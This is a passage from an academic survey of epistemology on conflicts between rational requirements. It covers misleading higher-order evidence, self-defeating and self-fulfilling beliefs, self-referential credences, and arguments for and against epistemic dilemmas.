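They support the first step with a case from John Turri. Two people believe that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that the Spurs will play the Pistons. Both conclude that the Spurs will win. One reasons correctly, but the other would have inferred any claim from any two beliefs. Only the first person's conclusion is justified, although both have the same evidence.

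The second step is more doubtful. Chitra believes that her sandwich will nourish her because earlier ones did, and she surely appreciates that her experience makes this likely. But she needn't believe, even in the background, that her experience makes her belief rational. If appreciating evidence means only treating it as a sign of the truth, she doesn't contradict herself. If it means judging that the evidence justifies the belief, the second step follows easily, but the first becomes very demanding. Young children seem to have many justified beliefs without any views about justification.

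The argument works better for Bianca, who presumably thought that her checks justified her belief and now thinks that they may not have. But it applies only to beliefs that she has formed on the basis of her evidence, so it doesn't show that her evidence can't support both the claim about the rope and the claim about her evidence. Two attitudes can each be rational to hold even if the person can't hold them rationally. *How Doxastic Justification Helps Us Solve the Puzzle of Misleading Higher-Order Evidence* argues that this makes it possible to keep both requirements and misleading higher-order evidence without accepting dilemmas.

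Grajner and Schmidt's second argument starts from the idea that nobody may have an irrational belief. They argue that this, together with some common assumptions about rationality, implies that an akratic person has at least one belief that she may not have. They direct both arguments at views like Lasonen-Aarnio's, Christensen's and Williamson's. The debate continues in Schmidt and Grajner's 2026 volume, which includes Grajner's chapter on higher-order evidence and trust in one's own intellect, and Williamson's chapter "Evidence in Disguise".

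### Letting the requirements compete

Knoks keeps both requirements and the possibility of misleading higher-order evidence, but treats the requirements as ideals that can give way to each other. His model resembles the default logic that Horty applies to conflicting information. In Holmes's case, three ideals apply:

- Holmes believes that the maid did it, because his evidence supports this.
- Holmes believes that his evidence does not support believing that the maid did it, because his evidence supports this too.
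- Holmes does not have both of those beliefs.

He can satisfy any two of these ideals but not all three. Under the logic, he ought to do only what follows from every largest possible set of ideals that he can satisfy together, and each pair is such a set. No particular belief follows from all three pairs, so it is not true that he ought to believe that the maid did it, nor that he ought not to believe it. But it does follow from all three pairs that he ought to have at least one of the two beliefs.

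| What Holmes believes | Ideals he violates | Does the model allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| That the maid did it, and that his evidence doesn't support believing this | Coherence | Yes |
| Only that the maid did it | Believing what his evidence supports about itself | Yes |
| Only that his evidence doesn't support believing that the maid did it | Believing what his evidence supports about the maid | Yes |
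| Neither | Both evidential ideals | No |

On this account, Holmes is fully rational if he does any of the first three things, much as someone who has promised to dine with two people on the same evening does all she can by keeping one promise. The drawback is that the same evidence can permit Holmes to believe that the maid did it and also permit him not to believe it. Knoks thinks this is acceptable in such an unusual case. He says Holmes needn't be allowed to switch back and forth, just as someone who can save only one of two drowning people shouldn't keep changing her mind after starting to save one of them.

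In a second version of the model, the ideals have different weights, which depend on the case. If all three differ in weight, a person should violate the one with the least weight. Suppose a security camera recorded someone who looks just like the maid committing the murder, and the drug is known to affect only complicated reasoning. Coherence might then have the least weight, and Holmes should have both beliefs. If the clues are complicated and he cares more about avoiding error than about finding the truth, he should perhaps give up his belief about the maid.

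Surprisingly, the logic can allow Holmes to violate coherence even when it is the weightiest ideal. This happens when coherence outweighs each evidential ideal but those two have equal weight. Neither evidential ideal is then set aside, because coherence alone doesn't determine which belief Holmes should drop. The logic therefore returns to the three pairs and still allows him to have both beliefs.

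Neither version allows him to suspend judgement on both questions, whatever the weights. Yet Smithies's non-ideal standard recommends this to Watson, and it seems a sensible response for a detective who has reason to think that he can't assess evidence at all. To allow it, Knoks would have to deny that Holmes's evidence supports both beliefs, or add an ideal that favours caution when one's judgement is in doubt.

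## Handling beliefs that change their own evidence

In the cases so far, a person's evidence about a question stays the same whichever belief she forms. Sometimes forming the belief changes the evidence. Tal and Silva adapt an example from the medieval philosopher John Buridan, in which Galileo considers a sentence for the first time:

B: I do not believe this sentence.

B is true exactly when Galileo doesn't believe it. He has never thought about B before, so he doesn't believe it, and he knows that he doesn't. He therefore has conclusive evidence that B is true. But if he believes B on that evidence, B becomes false. If he instead believes that B is false, and so doesn't believe B, then B is true and he is still wrong.

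A belief is self-defeating if holding it makes it false. B refers to itself, but Earl Conee and Roy Sorensen devised cases that raise the same problem without self-reference. Conee's brain physiologist knows that all of a person's "N-fibres" fire if and only if, on first considering the matter, the person judges that not all of them ever will. The physiologist now considers his own N-fibres for the first time. The claim that not all of them will fire is true exactly if he doesn't judge it true. Sorensen's student will pass an exam if and only if he studies, and will study if and only if he isn't sure that he will pass. So he will pass exactly if he isn't sure of it. The student has slightly more options than Galileo, because he can be fairly confident without being sure. But if he notices that he isn't sure, he can work out that he will pass, and that may make him sure.

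Sorensen objected that nobody could have enough evidence to believe that a claim is true if and only if she doesn't believe it. Tal and Silva find this objection implausible, and it is hard to accept for B, since that connection follows from what the sentence means.

Self-defeating beliefs can arise without strange brains or sentences. Suppose several new witnesses have backed Anna, and the juror hasn't yet made up her mind. Her evidence strongly supports the claim "the light was red, and I don't believe that it was". If she believes the whole claim, she believes that the light was red, so the second half is false. Philosophers call such a claim a Moore sentence, after G. E. Moore. Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, proves that in a standard logic of belief, every claim that a person cannot believe is equivalent to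 a Moore sentence. The logic assumes that people's beliefs are consistent and that people are always right about what they do and don't believe. If people can be wrong about their own beliefs, they can believe Moore sentences, but only when those sentences are false. The juror can easily avoid the problem by believing only the first half, but Galileo can't do the same because B has no harmless part.

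### Evident but not to be believed

Tal and Silva set out the conflict with two principles. Simple evidentialism is the view that it is rational to believe a claim if and only if one's total evidence strongly supports it. The principle of foreseen false belief is that it is not rational to believe a claim if one knows that believing it would ensure that it is false. Galileo's evidence strongly supports B, so simple evidentialism permits him to believe it. But he knows that believing B would make it false, so the second principle forbids him to believe it. On Feldman and Conee's stronger reading of justification, evidentialism would require him to believe B, so he would violate one of the principles whatever he did.

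The principle of foreseen false belief also rules out believing that B is false, which leaves only suspending judgement. Conee defends suspending judgement in *Evident, but rationally unacceptable* (1987). In the passages that Tal and Silva quote, he argues that Galileo loses nothing by withholding judgement, since he could not have had a true belief about B anyway, and that only withholding avoids every mistake. Conee also distinguishes having evidence that establishes a claim from having sufficient grounds for accepting it. The two normally go together, but Galileo has only the first.

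Oddly, this answer lets Galileo believe both that he doesn't believe B and that if he doesn't believe B, then B is true. Yet it forbids him to conclude that B is true. In the preface paradox, a long chain of inferences can go wrong because small risks of error build up. Here both premises are certain, but even a single inference goes wrong because believing B would make the first premise false. The answer still asks a lot of Galileo, who has to see that his evidence establishes B without coming to believe it.

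In *Evidence, Reasons, and Knowledge in the Reasons-First Program*, Silva and Bernecker use self-defeating beliefs to argue against Mark Schroeder's principle that evidence for a claim is always a reason to believe it. If belief aims at truth, and a person knows that believing a claim cannot achieve that aim, even evidence that entails the claim gives her no reason to believe it. They propose that evidence consists of reasons a person has that support the truth of a claim, and that a separate norm determines how she should respond to that evidence.

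The principle of foreseen false belief applies only when believing a claim would *ensure* that it was false, so it doesn't cover the runner who would probably lose if she believed that she would win. Conee covers her case in later work, where he holds that nobody has an epistemic reason to believe something if she knows that, once she believed it, her evidence would no longer support it on balance. The runner knows that confidence would give her strong evidence that she will lose, so she shouldn't form the belief, however good her evidence is now.

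### Requiring a position to know

Conee explains these verdicts by tying reasons for belief to knowledge. Believing B could never give Galileo knowledge, because nobody can know something false. Tal and Silva turn this idea into two versions of evidentialism:

- **First-order version.** It is rational to believe a claim if and only if one's evidence strongly supports it and one is in a position to know it.
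- **Higher-order version.** It is rational to believe a claim if and only if one's evidence strongly supports it and it is not rational to believe that one is not in a position to know it.

Both versions imply the principle of foreseen false belief, so on both, Galileo can't rationally believe B. They differ when evidence is misleading. Suppose the juror has heard only Anna, who honestly but mistakenly reports that the light was red. The juror isn't in a position to know that it was red, so her belief is irrational on the first-order version. On the higher-order version it can be rational, because she has no reason to think that Anna is wrong. This verdict is closer to what most epistemologists say about reasonable mistakes. The higher-order version also implies that if a lottery ticket-holder can rationally believe that she isn't in a position to know that her ticket will lose, she can't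 rationally believe that it will lose.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

The two versions do less well with self-fulfilling beliefs, which make their own content true. Consider again the truthful demon who will make a coin land whichever way you believe it will. You don't know what you will believe, so your evidence is evenly balanced and doesn't strongly support either outcome. On both versions, you should therefore suspend judgement.

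Tal and Silva point out that you can't keep suspending judgement. They assume that the coin lands heads if and only if you believe it will. Once you suspend judgement, you can tell that it will land tails, and you should believe that. This belief is stable. But under the two versions, you first had to suspend judgement, knowing that you would have to stop at once.

The second step depends on what the demon does if you have no belief. If he would toss the coin fairly, you could go on suspending judgement. If he would make it land heads, you would end up believing heads. In the original story he doesn't say. The problem is clearer in Gregory Antill's example of an eccentric billionaire who promises you a million dollars if you expect to become a millionaire. If you have no other prospect of becoming rich and you suspend judgement, you can be sure that you won't be a millionaire.

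This result weakens the case against simple evidentialism. Galileo's predicament seemed to refute the theory because the theory required him to believe B and then to stop. But if a theory can require people to adopt an attitude and immediately abandon it without being refuted, perhaps simple evidentialism can too. An obvious reply is that Galileo's revisions never end. When he stops believing B, his evidence supports it again, so he has to start believing it again.

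Tal and Silva give two answers, one of which is that B contains a hidden reference to time. If B means "I did not believe this sentence at noon yesterday", Galileo can believe it today without trouble. If it means "I do not *now* believe this sentence", it can be true at one moment and false the next, like "it is raining", and nobody thinks it irrational to keep revising one's beliefs about the weather. The comparison isn't convincing, because someone who watches the weather is right most of the time, while Galileo is wrong every time he believes B.

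Their other answer is that the knowledge-based versions can also require very long series of revisions. Suppose that a high credence in a claim makes it true, a low credence makes it false, and any credence in between makes the claim's chance of being true 0.0000001 higher than the credence. If you start at 0.5 and only credences above 0.9 count as high, you would have to raise your credence about four million times before you could stop. Tal and Silva admit that someone might find an important difference between a long process and an endless one, and there does seem to be one, since the long process ends in a true belief.

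The paper then considers dropping the requirement of evidential support. On the simplified first-order version, it is rational to believe a claim if and only if your evidence puts you in a position to know it. On the simplified higher-order version, it is rational to believe a claim if and only if your evidence ensures that it isn't rational to believe that you are not in a position to know it. You know that whichever belief you form about the demon's coin will be true, so you may form either one.

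| Version of evidentialism | Galileo's sentence | The demon's coin, if it lands heads only when you believe it will |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Believe it, then stop, then start again | Suspend judgement, then believe tails |
| With a position to know added | Suspend judgement | Suspend judgement, then believe tails |
| With only a position to know | Suspend judgement | Believe heads or believe tails |

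The simplified versions handle both cases without temporary attitudes, but they have other problems. The first-order version still implies that no false belief is rational. The higher-order version seems far too permissive about young children's beliefs. A one-year-old has no concept of being in a position to know something, so it is arguably never rational for her to believe that she isn't in such a position. It would then be rational for her to believe anything.

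One might also doubt that these views are still forms of evidentialism, since your evidence about the coin favours neither outcome. Tal and Silva reply that evidence about what you can know still determines what you may believe, and that knowing a claim would be true if you believed it is itself evidence about the claim. Silva and Bernecker say instead that you have a reason to believe the coin will land heads but no evidence that it will. Either way, the simplified versions work only if rational belief is permitted belief. If your evidence *required* you to believe everything you were in a position to know, you would have to believe both heads and tails.

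Foreseeing that a belief would be true if you held it may not be enough to make it rational. Selim Berker imagines a patient who will recover if she believes that she will, although 80% of people with her illness do not recover. Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, agrees with him that the patient isn't epistemically required to believe she will recover. The simplified versions only permit her to believe it. But many people will think that a patient who forms this belief is responding to its benefits rather than to evidence that it is true.

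### Credences that cannot settle

People sometimes avoid conflicts between beliefs by having intermediate credences. This doesn't help when the truth of a claim depends on the credence itself. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2016) adapts an example from Hilary Greaves in which Alice's insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence, and Alice can't hide how confident she is. She will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below 1/2.

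Suppose that Alice knows all this and knows her own credences. Then whatever credence she has that she'll get the promotion, she should have a different one. If her credence is 1/2 or more, she can infer that she won't get the promotion, so her credence should be 0. If it is below 1/2, she can infer that she will get it, so her credence should be 1.

Michael Caie argues that such cases tell against requiring credences to obey the laws of probability. His argument starts from the idea that credences should be accurate. A common measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, takes the difference between each credence and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), squares it and averages the results. Let *x* be Alice's credence that she will get the promotion and *y* her credence that she won't. If she doesn't get it, her inaccuracy is

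(*x*² + (1 − *y*)²) / 2,

and if she does, it is

((1 − *x*)² + *y*²) / 2.

Caie compares the scores that Alice would receive if she actually had each pair of credences:

| Credence that she will get it | Credence that she won't | What happens | Inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | No promotion | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | Promotion | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | Promotion | 0.5625 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No promotion | 0.25 |
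| 0.5 | 1 | No promotion | 0.125 |

The last pair has the lowest possible score. A credence of at least 0.5 prevents the promotion, so 0.5 is as close to the truth as Alice's first credence can get, while her second is exactly right. But the two credences add up to 1.5, and the laws of probability require them to add up to 1. The best pair that obeys those laws, 0.5 and 0.5, is twice as inaccurate. Caie concludes that if rational people aim at accuracy, it can be rational to have incoherent credences.

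This is surprising because philosophers often use accuracy to argue for coherence. They usually argue that for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are more accurate however things turn out. Here, too, the pair 0.25 and 0.75 is closer to the truth than 0.5 and 1 if Alice gets the promotion (an inaccuracy score of 0.5625 against 0.625), and also if she doesn't (0.0625 against 0.125). But Alice can't have a credence of 0.25 and miss the promotion, so the usual argument favours the coherent pair partly because of a score, 0.0625, that nobody in her position could receive.

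James Joyce, who developed the usual argument, replies by separating the act of adopting credences from the resulting state of mind. He compares the case to Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if and only if it predicted that you would take only that box and leave a second one containing a thousand dollars. Joyce's analogy assumes causal decision theory, which says you should take both boxes because your choice can't change what is in them. But if someone offers you a pill before the prediction is made that would cause you to take only the closed box, you should swallow it, so it can be rational to make yourself do something irrational. Similarly, adopting credences of 0.5 and 1 might be the best thing for Alice to do, even though having them is irrational.

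Carr thinks this reply is incomplete because of a case with self-fulfilling credences. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of managing a handstand will equal your credence that you will manage it. A credence of 1 or 0 would certainly be accurate, while a credence of 0.5 certainly wouldn't. So a person who aimed only at accuracy would have to become certain of success or certain of failure. Yet what the teacher told you favours neither, and a credence of 0.5 seems reasonable. Joyce's distinction doesn't help here, because the fault is in how you became certain that you will succeed, and there is nothing wrong with the certainty itself.

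Carr therefore rejects Caie's assumption that being rational means aiming at accuracy. This lets her keep coherence, but she acknowledges that it creates a problem. If rational people don't choose credences for their accuracy, the usual argument for coherence needs a new explanation of why it matters that other credences would have scored better in situations where nobody has them.

Campbell-Moore objects that, in other cases, Caie's test can require negative credences or different credences in logically equivalent sentences, and that its results depend on how one measures inaccuracy. The test is also sensitive to tiny changes in the example. In Carr's version, a credence of exactly 1/2 makes the claim true instead of false, and the best pair is then 0.5 and 0. So whether Alice should have credence 1 or 0 that she won't get the promotion depends on what her boss does in a borderline case.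 Campbell-Moore suggests using a person's current credences to assess how accurate other credences would be. That avoids Caie's conclusion but doesn't give Alice a credence she can keep. If her credence is 0.8, a credence of 0 looks best, and if it is 0, a credence of 1 does.

The argument that Alice can't settle on a credence assumes that she knows exactly what her credence is. *The Unity of Evidence and Coherence* makes a similar assumption about evidence, but people rarely know themselves this well. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) studies an idealised reasoner that revises its probabilities every day. When a sentence is true exactly if its probability that day is below some threshold, the reasoner's probabilities for it end up oscillating very close to the threshold. The paper compares this to someone facing a brain scanner that will call a claim true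 only if her confidence in it is below 80%. Her confidence can be so close to 80% that she can't tell what the scanner will do, and she can reasonably think it about 80% likely to call the claim true. Alice's credence that she'll get the promotion could likewise be so close to 1/2 that she didn't know which side it was on. Her credences would then be coherent, and nothing she knew about herself would force her to change them.

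This helps only a person with limited self-knowledge. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, proposes instead that people should suspend judgement in such cases, which she represents as having a range of credences. She grants that a new version of the problem can then arise for suspension itself. Suppose Alice's boss will promote her if and only if she either suspends judgement or expects to be turned down. If Alice suspends judgement and notices it, she can infer that she will get the promotion. Bowen responds that a person can have an indeterminate attitude to such a claim, so that there is no definite fact about whether they suspend judgement on it.

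### "It is irrational to believe this claim"

Graham Priest devised a case in which belief doesn't change the facts at all. Let R be the claim "it is irrational to believe R". There is a short argument that R is true:

1. Suppose that someone believes R. Since R is the claim that it is irrational to believe R, she believes R and also believes that it is irrational to believe it.
2. By the Enkratic requirement, that is irrational. She can't fix the problem by giving up one belief and keeping the other, because they are the same belief. So it is irrational to believe R.
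3. But that is exactly what R claims, so R is true.

According to the second step, it is irrational for anyone to believe R, and the third step completes a proof of R. If it is rational to believe what one has proved, then believing R is both rational and irrational for anyone who follows the argument.

Conee's explanation of Galileo's case doesn't apply to R. Galileo's evidence for B is that he doesn't believe it, and he would lose that evidence if he came to believe it. The proof of R has no premise about anyone's actual attitudes, so it is just as good after someone believes R.

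Philosophers who think that akrasia can be rational will reject the second step, but there is another argument for the same conclusion. Believing R is irrational if R is true and mistaken if R is false, so no belief in R can be both true and rational. If knowledge requires both, nobody is in a position to know R. On the first-order version of Tal and Silva's principle, it is therefore irrational to believe R. The same follows on the higher-order version for anyone who understands this argument. R is then true, and we again have a proof of something that nobody can rationally believe.

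A simple evidentialist can't accept either proof. If a sound proof gave someone conclusive evidence for R, it would be rational for that person to believe R, so R would be false. But a sound proof can't have a false conclusion. A simple evidentialist can reject the premises about akrasia and knowledge, but she faces her own version of the puzzle if she is certain of her theory and of what her evidence supports. If her evidence supports R, she can infer that it is rational to believe R, and so that R is false. If it doesn't, she can infer that it is irrational to believe R, and so that R is true. As with Alice, the solution may be that people can't be certain of so much about themselves. An evidentialist can't give that answer if she holds that it is always clear what one's evidence supports.

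A similar claim about credences causes trouble for Rational Reflection, which requires people to adopt whatever credence they suppose to be ideal. Let S be the claim "the ideally rational credence in S is below 1/2". Supposing the ideal credence in S is 0.3, S is certainly true, so one's credence should be 1. Supposing it is 0.7, S is certainly false, so one's credence should be 0. The principle gives the wrong answer for every value. The unmarked clock example showed that Rational Reflection fails for some bodies of evidence, but with S it fails whatever one's evidence is. Elga's weaker principle survives because it requires the credences supposed to be ideal to take account of that supposition too.

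### Credences about the liar sentence

Priest's claim resembles the liar sentence L, "L is not true". If L is true, then it isn't, and if it isn't true, then it is. So "L or not L", which looks like a harmless logical truth, seems to lead to a contradiction. In *Rational Illogicality*, Williams imagines two philosophers, Ada and Beth. Ada gives up classical logic and completely rejects "L or not L". Beth keeps classical logic, is certain of "L or not L", and denies that L is true if and only if L. If you have heard both, think one of them is right, and can't tell which, it seems reasonable to have a credence of 0.5 in "L or not L".

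But if rationality requires people to respect the correct logic, your credence is irrational whether Ada or Beth is right. It should be 0 by Ada's logic and 1 by Beth's. Since you think one of them is right, you have to agree that your credence is irrational, which makes you akratic.

Williams contrasts this with a disagreement about whether Valentin is in the kitchen or the garden. Someone with a credence of 0.5 that he is in the kitchen knows that either 0 or 1 would be more accurate. In one sense she ought to have one of those credences, but her uncertainty isn't irrational. Williams thinks the same is true of "L or not L". Facts about logic determine which credences would be accurate, just as facts about Valentin do, but they don't determine which are rational.

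His replacement, doxastic probabilism, requires a person's credences to fit the possibilities that *she* leaves open, whether or not they are logically possible. Her credence in a claim should be the average of its truth values in those possibilities, weighted by her confidence in each. If you divide your confidence equally between Ada's view, on which "L or not L" isn't true (0), and Beth's, on which it is (1), your credence in it should be

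0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

Williams supports this with a revised accuracy argument. Credences that violate classical logic are less accurate than some alternative in every situation classical logic allows. But you have a reason to prefer the alternative only if it is more accurate in every situation you take seriously, and you take Ada's view seriously.

The account still imposes substantial requirements. Suppose Sally is certain of *A* and of "if *A*, then *C*", and is 80% confident that modus ponens is valid. *C* must be true in the possibilities where modus ponens is valid, so her credence in *C* should be at least 0.8, and a credence of 0.5 would be irrational. By the same reasoning, the logician who may have taken a drug can coherently be less than certain of his theorem, as long as he leaves open a possibility in which it is false.

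Williams's solution works for "L or not L" because your credence in that claim doesn't affect whether it is true. It would not help Alice, who can infer from a credence of 0.5 that she won't get the promotion. It also puts few limits on which possibilities people leave open. Someone who left open that the light was both red and not red could be confident of both claims without violating doxastic probabilism. An evidentialist who adopted the solution would have to add that a person's evidence determines which possibilities she may leave open. She would then need to explain how an expert's testimony can make it reasonable to leave open a logical impossibility.

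## Deciding whether a remaining conflict is a true dilemma

Some conflicts remain even after a person has pooled her evidence, looked for defeaters and allowed for the effects of her own beliefs. Mabel, for example, still has clues that point to nobody and an expert's word that they point to the vicar. Four questions help to decide whether such a person faces a true dilemma, in which every attitude open to her violates some epistemic requirement:

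1. Is there a requirement on both sides, or only a permission on one of them?
2. Do both requirements come from the evidence, or does one come from a norm of truth or knowledge?
3. Does one requirement take precedence over the other?
4. Can she suspend judgement, and would that satisfy every requirement?

Answering the first question often shows that the conflict is not a true dilemma. If someone is permitted to believe that the demon's coin will land heads, and also permitted to believe that it will land tails, she does nothing wrong by believing just one. If one principle requires a belief and another only permits it, she satisfies both by holding it.

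### The replaced mug

You remember leaving your favourite mug in the dishwasher last night, and you see what looks exactly like it on the rack. But a thief stole the mug while you slept and left a perfect replica. Hughes (2017), in *Dilemmic Epistemology*, uses this case to argue that two epistemic norms can conflict. You ought to believe only truths, so you ought not to believe that your mug is in the dishwasher. You also ought to be rational, and with evidence this good it would be irrational not to believe it. He thinks that neither norm outweighs the other, and calls his view dilemmism.

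Clayton Littlejohn suggested to Hughes that rationality may only forbid irrational attitudes and never require rational ones. You could then satisfy both norms by taking no attitude at all, not even suspension. Hughes lists this as an alternative to his view without arguing against it, but his description of the case suggests a reply. He says that because you want to use the mug, forming no attitude about whether it is there would make no sense. That is plausible, but it relies on your practical interest in the mug. It is harder to say why someone without that interest would have to form any attitude.

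Your evidence in this case supports believing that your mug is in the dishwasher. It doesn't support any incompatible attitude, and the only objection to the belief is that it is false. An evidentialist can therefore avoid the dilemma by denying that there is a separate requirement to believe only truths. Hughes objects that this would leave no explanation of why it is irrational to believe something you know to be false. But an evidentialist can explain that, because anyone who knows a claim is false has excellent evidence against it.

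Hughes (2021), in *Epistemic Dilemmas Defended*, gives a better argument, using the norm that one ought to believe only what one knows. He thinks believing rationally means using dispositions that tend to produce knowledge. He argues that if there were nothing wrong with believing what one doesn't know, it would be unclear why rational beliefs had to come from such dispositions. Simion, Christoph Kelp and Harmen Ghijsen offer an explanation that avoids the dilemma, which is that knowledge makes a belief good without anyone being required to bring it about, much as sunshine makes a summer's day good. Hughes answers that nobody controls the weather, but a knife-maker can make sharp knives and therefore ought to. A closer comparison might be a knife-maker who doesn't know that his sharpness gauge is broken. His knives are bad, but it is less clear that he has failed to do what he ought.

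Whichever norm we use, a person in this kind of dilemma can't know that she is in it. If you could tell that your mug was gone, rationality would no longer require you to believe that it was there. Hughes adds that you deserve no blame for the false belief, since you have an excellent excuse. Mabel and the pilot who may have hypoxia, by contrast, can see both sides of their conflict.

### When one requirement takes precedence

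In *Epistemic Oughts and Epistemic Dilemmas*, Simion (2024) argues that most supposed dilemmas are ordinary conflicts in which one norm takes precedence. If you can keep a lunch appointment only by letting a child drown, you should miss the appointment. She treats defeaters the same way. If her four-year-old says that she has a cold and her doctor says that it is bronchitis, she should believe the doctor. She also holds that an undercut reason no longer creates any requirement.

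One norm can also take precedence over another because the other derives from it. In Simion's example, George, who habitually breaks his promises, promises to phone a colleague at a certain time. When his watch shows that the time has nearly come, he takes a nap because he doesn't mind being late. But his watch is fast, and he wakes up and phones at exactly the promised time. A promise-keeper would have relied on the watch and phoned too early, so George can't both keep his promise and act as a promise-keeper would. Simion denies that this is a dilemma, because the norm of acting like a promise-keeper derives from the norm of keeping promises, which is also why we say that George was lucky.

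This test seems to count against dilemmism in the mug case. Hughes himself derives the norm of rationality from the norm of knowledge, which would give knowledge precedence. He accepts that rationality can't outweigh the norm it depends on. But he points out that we judge irrational people more harshly than people who make reasonable mistakes, which suggests the opposite ranking. He concludes that the two failures are too different to weigh against each other, because one is a bad result on a particular occasion and the other reveals a bad disposition. Simion could accept nearly all of this. She and Hughes would agree that you go wrong in one way if you believe your mug is there and in another if you don't. They would disagree mainly about whether to call that a dilemma.

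### When suspending judgement is enough

In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a Nazi doctor tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will die, and says that both will die if she refuses. Simion accepts that this is a true moral dilemma, but thinks epistemic dilemmas are much rarer because people can usually suspend judgement. If one norm counts against believing a claim and an equally strong norm counts against disbelieving it, suspending judgement satisfies both. The juror who has heard Anna and Ben can do this. An epistemic version of Sophie's choice would also need a norm, at least as strong, against suspending judgement.

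Suspending judgement can itself violate a norm. If you suspend judgement about the mug, you respect the norm of truth but not the norm of rationality. Simion also considers a logic student who learns that she may have taken a drug that leaves people no better than chance at logic problems. Simion recommends that the student suspend judgement about a logical truth she has worked out correctly, but the laws of probability require certainty about logical truths. Field, in *Embracing Incoherence*, adds that suspending judgement can violate a duty to believe what one has sufficient evidence for, and notes that Simion herself defends such duties. In general, suspension works well when the evidence is balanced, but less well when the evidence favours one side and the pressure against believing it comes from elsewhere.

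Galileo's sentence is of this second kind, since all his evidence favours a claim that would be false if he believed it. Douglas Odegard described how all three attitudes can seem wrong in such cases. Even suspending judgement can seem wrong, because the person then fails to believe something she has adequate evidence for. Simion agrees with Conee that someone who foresees losing her evidence has no reason to believe the claim. If they are right, Galileo violates no norm by suspending judgement.

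Simion answers conflicts over higher-order evidence differently. She argues that evidence about what one's evidence supports always affects what that evidence supports. Either it weakens the original evidence, or the original evidence is strong enough to weaken it. So nobody can be justified in falsely believing that her evidence does *not* support a claim. This would prevent Holmes's conflict, in which his evidence supports both the maid's guilt and the claim that it doesn't support her guilt. But Simion allows justified false beliefs that one's evidence *does* support a claim, and Mabel seems to have such a belief about the vicar. If she does, her two attitudes still conflict.

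Simion tentatively proposes a harder case, about the departure time of a train, that works equally well with the traffic light. Anna says that the light was red, Ben says that it wasn't, and a third equally reliable person tells the juror that the two sides' evidence is not equally strong. Suspending judgement now seems wrong too. Simion also describes a version in which the third person is more reliable than the other two. She doubts that either case is a true dilemma, because the right response may be to suspend judgement about everything, including what the evidence supports.

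Whether it is a dilemma may depend on what the third person means. Suppose he means that one of the witnesses is more reliable, but doesn't say which. The juror then has no more reason to side with Anna than with Ben, so the probability that the light was red is still 0.5 and she can suspend judgement without conflict. Suppose instead he means that her total evidence favours one side. That is false, but she has good reason to believe him. She then has Mabel's problem, because suspending judgement about the light fits her evidence but conflicts with what she has reason to believe about that evidence.

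### Two ways to derive a contradiction

If the answers to these questions leave requirements that a person can't satisfy together, we might still wonder whether such a situation is logically possible. Let *Bp* mean "you believe *p*" and O mean "it ought to be that". A dilemma of the kind Hughes describes consists of two claims:

- O(*Bp*): you ought to believe *p*.
- O(not *Bp*): you ought not to believe *p*.

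These don't contradict each other, because the negation of the first is "it is not the case that you ought to believe *p*". But each of two pairs of plausible principles turns them into a contradiction. The first pair connects what you ought to do with what you may do:

1. By "ought implies may", if you ought to do something, you may do it. So you may believe *p*.
2. By duality, you may do something if and only if it is not the case that you ought not to do it. So it is not the case that you ought not to believe *p*.
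3. This contradicts O(not *Bp*).

The second pair connects what you ought to do with what you can do:

1. By agglomeration, the two obligations combine, so you ought both to believe *p* and not to believe *p*.
2. By "ought implies can", you can both believe *p* and not believe *p*.
3. But that is logically impossible.

In standard deontic logic, agglomeration would turn a single dilemma into an obligation to do everything, even without "ought implies can". This is because, in that logic, you ought to do whatever follows from something you ought to do, and everything follows from a contradiction.

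Hughes rejects "ought implies may" and agglomeration. He keeps duality, so in a dilemma both believing and not believing are impermissible. He argues that anyone who accepts duality and "ought implies may" has already ruled out dilemmas, so opponents can't use "ought implies may" as independent evidence against them. Against agglomeration, he imagines that you promise Jack you will meet him and not Jill, and promise Jill you will meet her and not Jack. You seem to have two obligations, but it makes little sense to say that you are obliged to meet both of them and neither of them.

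Rejecting agglomeration makes the logic more complicated. If a traveller ought to carry a passport and ought to carry a visa, she surely ought to carry both, but without agglomeration we can't derive this from a general rule. In *The Unity of Evidence and Coherence*, Smithies objects that we must either leave such inferences unexplained or restrict the principles that explain them, and he doubts that accepting dilemmas justifies this. Hughes thinks it does, because deontic logic has many other problems and dilemmism preserves two plausible norms. The complication may also be fairly small. In Lou Goble's logic, two obligations combine whenever it is permissible to fulfil both, so the traveller's obligations still combine but Jack and Jill's don't.

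Hughes can accept that you ought to do something only if you can do it, since you can believe *p* and you can also not believe it. But he has to reject the stronger principle that you can satisfy all your requirements together. One argument for that principle involves a medic with a hundred poisoned patients and a single dose of the cure. She doesn't seem to be required to cure each of them, though she would be if she had a hundred doses. Hughes replies that this is much less obvious when there are only two patients, and that no epistemic case involves a vast number of incompatible requirements. But the preface paradox may be an exception. If the historian must believe each of her 300 well-supported claims, believe that at least one of them is false, and be consistent, she has 302 requirements that she can't satisfy together. Here too, it is tempting to say that she isn't subject to all of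 them.

Critics also complain that dilemmism gives people no useful guidance. Hughes answers that someone looking at the replica mug can't tell that her belief is false, so every theory that includes a norm of truth leaves her without guidance. This is a good reply for hidden dilemmas, but it doesn't help the pilot, who knows she may be impaired and wants to know how confident to be.

### Value and blame

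Smithies raises a further objection in *The Unity of Evidence and Coherence*. He says that being epistemically rational always has some value, and that it consists in satisfying all the requirements of rationality. But nobody can satisfy them all in a dilemma, and something logically impossible can't have value, so rationality would lose its value in those cases.

A dilemmist can respond that each requirement still has value when a person can't satisfy both. If you keep your promise to Jack, you do something worthwhile, even though you break your promise to Jill. Smithies considers a more modest response, that rationality is valuable only as far as people can achieve it. He prefers a theory on which full rationality is always possible and valuable. That is a reason to look for such a theory, but it doesn't prove that requirements can't conflict.

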